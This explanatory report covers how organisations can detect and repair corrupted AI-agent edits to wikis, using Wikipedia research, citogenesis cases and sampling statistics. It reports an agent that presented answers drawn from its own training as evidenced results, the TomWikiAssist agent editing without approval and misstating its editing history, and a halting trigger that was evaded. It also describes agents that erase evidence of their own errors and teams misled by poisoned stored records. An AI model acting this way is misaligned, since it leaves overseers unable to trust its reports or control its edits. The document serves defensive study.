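*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that looks for facts on Wikipedia that other Wikipedia pages contradict. CLAIRE takes one short factual statement and searches Wikipedia for related passages. An agent reads them, searches again if necessary, and looks up unfamiliar terms and people who share a name. It then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, and a person makes the final decision.

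In one case, an article stated that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. The error was still there when Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, reviewed the study.

To estimate how common such contradictions are, the researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them (52% precision). This suggests that at least 3.3% of the facts on the English Wikipedia (±1.7 percentage points) contradict another fact there. The share could be higher because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

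The detection rate is harder to establish. Semnani and colleagues also built a test set from facts that a simpler search had picked out as suspicious. CLAIRE's AUC on it was 0.751. Its accuracy of 69.3% and F1 score of 69.6% imply that it flagged about 86% of the inconsistent facts and about 42% of the consistent ones. It wrongly flagged so many because the consistent facts had already looked suspicious; in the random sample, it wrongly flagged only about 3%. The 86% is probably too high, because people had used CLAIRE to find the contradictions in the test set, so any that it couldn't find are missing. But these results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models should do better.

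More than half of the contradictions in the full collection involved numbers, which is encouraging for detecting edits such as a changed waiting time. Many false alarms came from different things with the same name, rounding, or facts about different periods. A company wiki would probably produce similar false alarms, such as when the test and live databases share a name but have different time limits.

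People can use the results even if the system isn't accurate enough to act alone. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found an average of 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. The researchers already knew that the articles contained several inconsistencies, so editors would find fewer on ordinary pages.

All the experiments cost less than $4,000, but checking the whole English Wikipedia would cost about $24 million even at one cent per fact, since the study's estimates imply that it contains about 2.4 billion facts. At the same price, checking a company wiki with 200,000 facts would cost $2,000, and checking only the facts that each edit changes would cost much less.

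A contradiction search can catch a bad edit only if another page is still right. If an agent wrongly changes the wait to 5 in one runbook, then changes it in every other runbook to keep the wiki consistent, it removes the evidence of its own mistake. Agents that maintain wikis are often assigned to find and fix contradictions. It is safer to have them report a contradiction and leave both versions in place until somebody checks the original source.

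### Provenance and the 20 answers

Provenance is the record of who or what wrote a statement, when, on whose instruction and from which source. It can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it doesn't establish that the statement is true.

*Beyond Memory* describes a project in which two researchers and their agents kept a wiki about a program that answers questions using company websites. The wiki pages for two experiments, each run on a different manufacturer's site, recorded that the program had answered all 20 of its questions. Later, while testing a new version, one researcher noticed an answer that listed "prior knowledge" of the company as its source. The agent couldn't read the evidence on the page and had filled in the answer from its training.

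The researcher then went back to the earlier experiments. The program had counted every response as an answer, including "not visible on this page". Because the project had saved the responses, the researcher could filter these out without repeating the experiments. Only 14 answers in one experiment and 12 in the other had evidence behind them. After the researcher fixed the program and reran both experiments, each had 18 such answers.

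*Beyond Memory* treats this as an example of a wider problem, agents recording projections as measured facts. The wiki had correctly copied the 20 from the program's own total, so a check against that total would have passed. The error was visible in the individual responses, which is a good reason to keep raw output as well as summaries.

To guard against this, the wiki's template requires real script output to support every number. The wiki's log takes the name of the person responsible from the version-control settings so that the agent doesn't make one up. A company should also record the account, the time and the exact version of the source automatically, because an agent that misreads a source may also describe it wrongly.

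The audit depended partly on luck, since it began with an agent that openly gave "prior knowledge" as its source. The filter looked for phrases that expressed doubt, so it could have missed a confident answer from the model's training. The corrected counts of 14 and 12 may therefore still be too high. This was a single project with two researchers, and the people who reported it had built the template.

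### False statements that become their own source

All these checks are weaker if the outside evidence was copied from the page. In March 2009, the Irish student Shane Fitzgerald added an invented quotation to Wikipedia's article on the composer Maurice Jarre, who had just died. Wikipedia's editors removed it twice, once after six minutes, but his third attempt lasted about 25 hours. CJR's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009) reports that newspapers in several countries printed the quotation in their obituaries, and that most didn't know it was fake until Fitzgerald told them. Anyone who then checked the quotation against the press would have found respectable sources for it.

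In July 2008, another student, 17-year-old Dylan Breves, wrote on Wikipedia as a joke that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as a "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. About a year later he found the name on hundreds of other websites, and British newspapers later used it too, according to *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014). Wikipedia's article eventually cited one of those newspapers as the source for the name.

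Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents records such cases, in which an article cites a source that took its claim from Wikipedia. In one, an editor falsely credited the composer Ronnie Hazlehurst with a pop hit. Several obituaries repeated the claim, and somebody put it back into Wikipedia, citing one of them. A program that compared the claim with the cited obituary would have approved it.

A small calculation shows how much copying matters. Suppose 2% of the numbers on a wiki are wrong, and two people who independently get a number wrong choose the same wrong value one time in ten. Suppose also that two pages give the same waiting time.

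| How the second page got its number | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | about 0.004% |
| A 10% chance that it was copied | about 0.2% |
| Certainly copied | 2% |

If the second page is a copy of the first, the chance of error is the same as for one page alone. Even a 10% chance of copying makes a shared error about 50 times as likely as with independent pages.

Inside a company, copies can appear quickly. An assistant uses the runbook to answer a question in chat, an agent summarizes the chat in a weekly report, and another agent cites the report when it updates the runbook. The chat message that replaced the outage review may also be a copy, if the colleague remembered the number from reading the page.

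Tools that look for new sources could make the problem worse. Scientific American describes SIDE, an early system that finds poorly supported claims on Wikipedia and searches the internet for better citations. Wikipedia users who compared its suggestions with the existing citations preferred the suggestions 21% of the time and the existing ones 10% of the time. Such a search is useful when a claim is true, but it would also have had hundreds of websites to cite for a false claim like the "Brazilian aardvark".

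A simple test is to compare dates. A source that is newer than the claim may be a copy of it, and every newspaper that mentioned the Brazilian aardvark did so after Breves's edit. An older source is better, but it could still share an earlier mistake. Distinctive wording can also reveal copying. Nobody else would have invented the quotation Fitzgerald made up, so any newspaper that printed it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from him, but a bare "5" could have come from many places. For the runbook, the best evidence is something that doesn't depend on anyone reading the wiki, such as the database's log of how long past outages lasted.

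### Agents' deference to stored records

A checking agent can have good evidence against a record and still accept it. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied teams of three agents that answered multiple-choice questions using records from earlier tasks. Some records contained a false statement, although the team had solved the earlier task correctly. The researchers compared the effect of such a record with that of a dishonest teammate who made the same false claim directly.

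The table shows how often the team switched to the false answer on questions it otherwise got right. In the last column, no dishonest agent took part in answering the questions.

| Questions | False claim from a teammate | False claim in a stored record |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 3.6% | 22.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 18.1% | 60.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 11.9% | 49.3% |

In one medical question, the agents had to choose which drug to avoid in a patient with heart disease. When a teammate made a false claim, another agent refuted it and the team answered correctly. In a run where the claim also appeared in a stored record, an agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but chose the wrong one because it matched the record.

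How much the agents deferred depended on the memory's design. When a system selected and organized records before agents saw them, the false record alone changed between 9.9% and 18.4% of answers. With this design, a dishonest teammate was more persuasive than the record on common misconceptions. The main tests used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and stronger models may defer less, although a larger open model showed the same general pattern.

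An auditing agent helped least where it was least able to check the facts. When a dishonest teammate also argued for the false answer in the record, the team switched to it on 32.5% of reasoning problems and 79.1% of medical questions. Counting only the cases the auditor failed to flag, those figures fell to 15.7% and 67.2%. An auditor can rework a reasoning problem from the transcript, but the transcript doesn't contain the medical knowledge needed to check a medical answer. Checking a waiting time in a runbook is more like checking a medical answer.

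A company that uses an agent to review edits should therefore not let it treat the wiki as the authority on what the wiki ought to contain. The company could give the agent the outage log first, ask how long an operator should wait, and only then show it the page. The agent would commit to an answer before the page could influence it, though that answer could still be wrong. Ahn and Chang didn't test this arrangement.

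Correcting a false record may not undo its effects. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed research on agents that store and reuse their experience, and found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has already derived from a bad record. A repair has to reach every place where the false information could be used again, because an attacker needs only one route to succeed. If a waiting time wrongly changed from 15 to 5 has spread to a summary, a second runbook and an agent's saved instructions, restoring the 15 on the original page leaves three copies of the 5. One of them could later serve as the source for changing the page back to 5.

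### Facts recorded nowhere else

Some statements can't be checked against outside evidence. A switching script may contain the 60-second limit, but that doesn't show whether the limit is right. A manager may have chosen it in a meeting without minutes, based on how many orders the company could afford to lose.

Reasons are especially easy to corrupt. Suppose the runbook says operators wait 15 minutes because the main copy usually recovers within ten, and an agent edits it to say they are waiting for a slow disk check. The wait time is still right, every command still works, and no other page discusses the reason. Two years later, the company buys faster disks, and an engineer sensibly cuts the wait to 5 minutes, based on the false reason.

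Local knowledge has the same weakness. A page may warn staff not to restart a server on the last Friday of the month, or name the one supplier contact who answers at weekends. If an agent removes the warning as clutter, only someone who remembers why it was there can object. That person may have left the company, or read the new version so often that they now remember it as the original.

The page history may then be the only evidence left. It can't show that the old statement was true, but a reviewer can still ask for a reason before accepting the new one. For new decisions, the company can record who decided, when and why in a place that agents can read but not edit, so that the next reviewer can compare the page with that record.

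## How an organization can build and measure its own detection

A hypothetical company's agents make 500 edits to its wiki every working day, or 10,000 in a month of 20 working days. Reading every edit, at two minutes each, would take almost 17 hours a day. The company can spare about one full-time reviewer, so it has to choose which edits that person reads and estimate how many bad ones get through.

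### Accounts, approval and provenance

The company starts by giving each agent its own account. If agents edit through employees' accounts, nobody can later list everything one agent changed. Wikipedia's bot policy also requires each bot to edit only from a separate account whose name makes clear that it is a program, and the bot's operator must repair any damage it does.

Wikipedia approves bots task by task. The operator describes exactly what the bot will do and how fast, and a group of experienced volunteers usually allows a short supervised trial before deciding. A completely new task usually needs a new request. The company could likewise approve an agent to copy version numbers from release notes after an engineer has read its first 200 edits. The agent would need another trial before it could merge runbooks. But a clean trial proves little about rare errors. If an agent corrupts one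 edit in 1,000, a 200-edit trial has an 82% chance of containing no corrupt edits.

Parts of the policy don't suit a company. Wikipedia hides approved bots' edits from the recent-changes list by default, and a company should turn that setting off. Wikipedia also tells operators to run bots slowly enough for people to review the edits, but the usual ceiling is 20 edits a minute. At that rate, an agent could make the company's 500 daily edits in 25 minutes, so the company should base its own ceiling on how many edits its reviewers have time to check.

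Wikipedia's policy also generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as spelling corrections. Nearly everything an agent does to a runbook depends on context. A company that lets agents edit runbooks unsupervised therefore takes a risk that Wikipedia mostly avoids, and has good reason to measure it.

Each edit should also include a record of where it came from, including the requester's name and the task. In the wiki template from *Beyond Memory*, the agent saves each log entry separately so that anyone can trace it later. The template's settings for one coding agent let the agent save changes to its own copy without asking, but not send them to the shared copy.

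When a Wikipedia bot makes an edit at someone's request, it must disclose who asked and verify their identity in a way that is hard to fake. A company's agent should likewise take the requester's identity from the login system, because anyone can write "the database team wants this changed" in a comment.

### TomWikiAssist and Wikipedia's rule on language models

In a March 2026 case, such rules gave a Wikipedia editor grounds to block an AI agent, but volunteers had first detected it from its writing. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, describes a new account that edited pages on AI safety and forecasting and created several articles. Volunteers who check new articles flagged the writing as AI-generated on March 6. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, and an editor blocked it. The block was for running unapproved bot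 scripts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). The agent wrote on its blog that the block was fair because "I hadn't filed for approval".

Editors found the account by recognizing a writing style. The approval rule didn't help with that, but it let them block the account without first proving that any of its edits were false. An agent that changes a 15 to a 5 writes too little to have a recognizable style. The Wikipedian also notes that an agent can edit at a human pace, so monitoring for unusually fast editing would miss it. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had connected through home internet addresses, ignored warnings and disclosed nothing, and they blocked it too.

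TomWikiAssist was harder to stop than to block. One editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features and halt the agent. This worked the first time but failed about a week later, and the editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. A company should stop an agent by withdrawing its account's permission to write, which works whatever the agent's code does. More than one person should be able to withdraw that permission, in case the operator is asleep.

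The agent also claimed on its blog that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian dates the agent's first edits to that same week. Investigators should take dates from the page history, not from the agent.

On March 20, Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a stricter guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, and may use one for translation under separate guidance. The previous rule covered only articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports about language models.

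A company that wants agents to edit can't copy the ban, but two of the guideline's cautions still apply. Style alone doesn't justify sanctions, because some people write like language models. A model asked only to polish a passage may also change its meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it. Edits that an agent labels "copyedit" therefore need checking like any others.

The approval rule and the ban don't restrain an operator who ignores them, as the case of the OpenAI agents on Wikimedia's sites showed. Greig reports that the Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to run their systems so that website owners "can easily identify" them. A company with its own knowledge base decides who gets an account, but an employee can still paste an agent's text into a page under their own name, so the company should check some of its employees' edits too.

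### Ranking pages by possible harm

The company ranks its pages before any edits arrive. For each page, someone who knows the subject considers what would happen if a reader followed a wrong version, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Runbooks for switching or deleting live systems rank highest, along with payment rules and files such as AGENTS.md that contain instructions for other agents. Readership is a poor guide to a page's importance because hardly anyone reads an outage runbook until there is an outage.

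Suppose 25 of the 500 daily edits affect the highest-ranked pages. Someone who knows the system must approve each of these before it goes live, ideally after checking it against evidence from outside the edit. The other 475 go live immediately, and software picks 50 of them at random for a reviewer to read afterward.

| Pages | Edits a day | Edits someone reads | Minutes per edit | Minutes a day |
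|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible harm | 25 | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| All others | 475 | 50 | 5 | 250 |

The total is 500 minutes, slightly more than one working day. Splitting the work among several people would probably be better, since the engineer who understands the database may know nothing about refunds.

An approver should see the proposed edit compared with both the current page and the last version that somebody checked in full. The second comparison can reveal that ten small edits have together softened a warning. Agents shouldn't be able to change a page's rank, and a new page that copies text from a high-ranked page should inherit that page's rank. Otherwise an agent tidying the wiki could move the standby warning to a page that nobody has to approve.

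The software has to choose the 50 at random, after the agents have saved their edits, because people would tend to pick edits that look odd or are quick to read. Reviewers could also read edits that a scoring model flags, but the company should count those separately because they don't represent the rest.

### What a random sample can show

Let *p* be the share of edits that are corrupt and *r* the chance that a reviewer recognizes a corrupt edit when reading it. Each randomly chosen edit then leads to a discovery with probability *pr*. The chance of no discovery in *n* edits is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one corrupt edit is

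1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ.

Suppose 0.1% of edits are corrupt and reviewers recognize half of those they read.

| Edits reviewed | Working days at 50 a day | Chance of finding at least one corrupt edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 78% |
| 6,000 | 120 | 95% |

The company would need about six months to be 95% sure of finding even one corrupt edit to the lower-ranked pages. In that time its agents would make 57,000 edits to those pages, and about 57 would be corrupt. The sample would contain about six of those, and reviewers would recognize about three.

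So the sample helps measure corruption but does little to remove it. Reviewers read about one in ten of these edits and recognize half of the corrupt ones they read, so they catch only about 5% of the corruption. Other checks and the people who use the pages have to find the rest.

Finding nothing is also informative, but less so than it may seem. Suppose a month's sample of 1,000 edits turns up no corrupt ones. The highest *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that would produce this result 5% of the time:

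(1 − *pr*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05.

This gives *pr* ≈ 0.3%, so *p* ≈ 0.6% when *r* = 50%. A good shortcut for estimating *p* is 3/(*nr*). At 0.6%, as many as 57 of that month's 9,500 edits could be corrupt even though the reviewers found none. A manager who reports "no errors in 1,000 edits" should report that figure too.

The upper bound applies to the month the company sampled. If the company switches to a new model the next month, it has to start again.

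A company can sample riskier pages more heavily if it weights the results, since a simple total would make the less heavily sampled pages look safer than they are. If reviewers read one in five edits to troubleshooting guides and one in twenty edits to glossary pages, each corrupt edit they find in a guide represents about five, and each one in the glossary about twenty.

Random selection also works well against an editor who is trying to avoid detection, because the editor can't predict which edits it will pick. The editor can still lower *r* by making each edit harder to recognize.

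### Planting errors inside the company

The calculations above assumed that *r* is 50%, but the company doesn't know its actual value. It can't take the value from the public experiments on Wikipedia, where the share of planted errors caught ranged from almost none to all, so it has to measure *r* by planting errors in its own knowledge base.

Suppose the company adds 40 fake edits, about two a day, to the month's 1,000 real ones, and reviewers catch 14. The estimate of *r* is 14/40, or 35%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%. To narrow that interval to about five percentage points either way, the company would need roughly 350 fake edits.

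With *r* lowered to 35%, the company needs to review about 8,600 edits, rather than the 6,000 calculated earlier, for a 95% chance of finding a corrupt one. If it finds none in a month's sample, the upper bound on *p* is about 0.9% rather than 0.6%, or about 1.4% if *r* is at the low end of its interval.

The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that agents really make. The 14 catches might break down like this:

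| Planted change | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 10 | 6 |
| Deleted exception | 10 | 3 |
| True sentence moved to the wrong step | 10 | 1 |
| Source replaced by one that doesn't support the claim | 10 | 4 |

If nearly all of the agents' real errors are wrong numbers, the relevant rate is closer to 60% than to 35%. But ten of each kind is too few to be confident. The 95% interval runs from about 31% to 83% for wrong numbers and from about 2% to 40% for moved sentences. The company can combine several months of tests to compare the two kinds more reliably.

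A reviewer who objected to every edit would catch all 40, so the company also has to count false alarms, which it can do using the 1,000 real edits. If reviewers object to 30 of them and an engineer confirms only 2 as corrupt, the reviewers have wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound edits.

The test probably makes reviewers look better at catching errors than they are in normal work. With 40 planted errors in about 1,000 edits, they find something wrong every few days. If only 0.1% of real edits are corrupt, a reviewer without planted errors might go months without seeing one and find it harder to stay alert. So it could be useful to keep planting a few errors even after the company has a good estimate of *r*. Staff should know that tests take place but not when.

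### Keeping planted errors away from operators and agents

The safest way to test reviewers is to show them a planted error that is never saved to the wiki. The reviewing tool can display a fake diff with a frozen copy of the page, so nobody can follow the wrong instruction during an outage and no agent can read it. The tool has to show frozen copies for real edits too, or reviewers will soon learn to recognize the tests.

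This measures only whether reviewers recognize an error they read. To learn whether ordinary readers would notice one, the company has to put an error on a live page. The error must be harmless if somebody acts on it, which rules out the database runbook, but a wrong date for the last office move would be acceptable. A test with a harmless error can't show how quickly readers would notice a dangerous one, since they may pay more attention to a waiting time than to a date.

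Before planting a false sentence, the tester records it, the original sentence, the page and a removal time in a list that neither reviewers nor agents can read. At least one other person should have access in case the tester is away. Software restores the original sentence at the set time, or immediately if anyone declares an emergency involving the page. It should restore only that sentence, because reverting the whole page would also discard any good edits made since.

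Agents need a separate safeguard because an agent can copy an error into a summary within seconds. The wiki can send agents the original page while showing the false sentence to people. The company also has to exclude the false sentence from search indexes, exports and any assistant that answers questions from the wiki. To test an agent that reviews edits, the company can run it on an isolated copy of the wiki and block it from sending messages or writing to other systems.

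After the test, someone searches the company's systems for copies of the false statement. An unusual value makes copies easier to find, but it may also make the error easier to notice, which would inflate the measured detection rate. If the search finds a copy, the safeguards have failed, and the company should stop planting errors on live pages until it knows why.

### Comparing two reviewers

Planted errors test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. A second method uses real errors. Two reviewers read the same edits separately, and the company compares what they found.

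Suppose an agent has merged the company's old runbooks in 1,000 edits. Reviewer A finds 12 corrupt edits and Reviewer B finds 10, with 6 in common, and an engineer confirms them all. B found 6 of A's 12, or half. If B also found half of all the corrupt edits, B's 10 imply a total of 20. In general,

estimated total = (number A found × number B found) / number both found.

Here that is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers found 16 different corrupt edits between them, so about 4 remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard small-sample correction gives a total of about 19, and the true total could plausibly be as high as 25.

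The method needs a batch with a fair number of errors. In this batch, 2% of the edits are corrupt. If the rate were 0.1%, each reviewer would have to read about 20,000 edits for the batch to include 20 corrupt ones.

The formula also assumes that B is as likely to find the errors A missed as the ones A found. Two reviewers built on the same language model are likely to break this assumption, because they learned from the same data and tend to miss the same things. Suppose the batch contains 40 corrupt edits, of which 20 contradict a document the model can read and 20 contradict facts that engineers know but never wrote down. Two copies of the model might find 12 and 10 of the first 20, with 6 in common, and none of the others. The estimate would again be 20, half the true number.

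Copies of one model may also find nearly the same errors among those they can detect. If they had 9 finds in common, the estimate would fall to about 13. Giving one copy a different name or a sterner prompt probably wouldn't help much.

People have the same problem to a lesser degree, since everyone notices obvious errors. Pairing a database engineer with a model that compares claims with their sources should reduce the overlap, but it could reduce it too much. If the engineer mostly finds dangerous steps and the model mostly finds misquoted sources, they might have only 3 errors in common, and the estimate would rise to 40 even if the true total were 20. The company should therefore compare the estimate with the results of its planted-error tests. A model that finds none of the planted errors that conflict with unwritten facts is probably missing real errors of that kind too.

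### When approval is worth the delay

A rough test of whether an edit should wait for approval is whether

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the share of edits that are corrupt, *d* is the share of those that the approver catches, *H* is the harm that a corrupt edit would do before someone else found it, and *C* is the average cost of putting one edit through approval.

Suppose an approver spends ten minutes on each edit, which costs $10. The approver wrongly rejects 4% of good edits, at a cost of $50 each, which adds about $2 per edit. The delay adds another $3 on average, so *C* is $15. If 0.1% of edits are corrupt and the approver catches half of those, approval pays when a corrupt edit would do more than $30,000 of harm. For a database runbook, where an error could cost $100,000 in lost orders, approval prevents $50 of expected harm per edit and is worth the $15. For a glossary, where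 an error would waste $200 of people's time, it prevents only ten cents of expected harm per edit.

The threshold depends on the job as well as the page. If 2% of an agent's edits are corrupt when it merges runbooks, approval is worth its cost once the harm from a corrupt edit exceeds $1,500. The company might therefore let an agent update phone numbers on an ordinary page without approval, but require it when the same agent reorganizes that page.

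These dollar figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate *H*. The calculation still helps compare pages, because the possible harm can be hundreds of times greater on one page than on another, a difference far larger than any likely error in the cost of a reviewer's time.

Delaying a correction can be dangerous. If the company has installed a faster database and the old 15-minute wait is now wrong, the wrong number stays in use until someone approves the change. Wikipedia's bot policy tells operators to run less urgent tasks, such as renaming categories, more slowly than urgent ones, such as reverting vandalism. A company could let an on-call engineer publish an urgent change immediately and have a second engineer check it within the hour. For other pending changes, the page could show a notice that someone has proposed a different waiting time, with the phone number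 of the person to call.

False alarms do harm beyond the lost edit. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) cites research which found that anti-vandalism bots make newcomers less likely to stay, because the bots revert good-faith edits that look suspicious. Employees are unlikely to resign over a rejected wiki edit, but someone whose correct fixes keep being rejected may stop reporting errors, or may start pasting the agent's text into pages under their own name to avoid the queue, leaving the company without a record of where the text came from.

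### Repairing the damage

Suppose a reviewer finds that an agent wrongly changed the wait in the database runbook from 15 minutes to 5. The reviewer restores the 15-minute wait and withdraws the agent's permission for that kind of task. The reviewer also tells the operators, since some of them may remember the wrong number or have it in their notes. If anyone switched the database while the wrong number was in the runbook, an engineer should check for lost orders.

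Reviewers next check the agent's other edits. There may be 2,400, too many to read, but the provenance records can narrow the search. If 34 of those edits relied on the same outdated design document, a reviewer can read all 34. Spot-checking the rest can't rule out further corruption, because if reviewers catch 35% of corrupt edits and find none in a random 100, up to about 8% of the edits could still be corrupt.

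Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content covers this kind of cleanup. It allows editors to revert a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one. The person must have a history of AI use, and further conditions apply, such as a block for that use or the person's consent. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of ones that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore a removed passage after checking the text and its sources, but they then take responsibility for it.

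This makes sense on Wikipedia, where removing an unsupported paragraph seldom endangers anyone. It would be riskier in a company, where a mass revert could restore dangerous errors the agent had corrected. The company could use mass reverts for low-ranked pages and have an engineer review each edit to high-ranked ones. The requirement that edits share a timing and pattern is worth copying for both kinds of page, since it keeps jobs the agent did well out of the cleanup.

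The reviewer then has to find the places where the 5 was copied. Some will cite the runbook, and a search through the provenance records will find those. Others, including chat summaries, training slides and agents' saved instructions, will give the number without a source. People may have reworded the instruction, so the reviewer should also search for phrases such as "five minutes" and "switch almost immediately".

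*Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests software that spreads one correction to related entries. The software maintains a dictionary of technical names, each built from shorter codes. When an expert corrects the meaning of a code, a language model infers what changed, finds the entries that contain the code and drafts new descriptions. The dictionary doesn't change until the expert approves the drafts.

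One test used 240 simulated corrections to drug descriptions, 160 of which needed to spread to other entries. The system misclassified one of these as a change in wording and ignored it. For the other 159, it found every entry that needed updating. But six of the corrections also produced 139 false matches, because one drug's name appeared inside another's. For example, a correction to "rutin" also brought up "ibrutinib". The system then drafted 115 wrong revisions of descriptions that had been right.

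A company could easily make the same mistake with the runbook, because a simple search for "5 minutes" also finds "15 minutes". An agent that replaced every match could corrupt pages that were correct.

The system would probably miss more on an ordinary wiki. Each dictionary entry is linked to the codes it contains, but a page of prose may depend on the 15-minute wait without mentioning it. For example, a staffing plan might assume that an operator has time to call a colleague before switching. Four engineers who tried the system on their own company's data also worried about how far a change would spread, and said that reviewing the proposals one at a time was slow. Guo and colleagues showed them a list of affected entries, but the list didn't make the effect of a change clear enough.

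The company should fix or retire the design document first, because if it still gives 5 minutes, an agent that reads it next week may "correct" the runbook again. The company should then fix the runbook and the pages with text copied from it before letting the agent resume the task.
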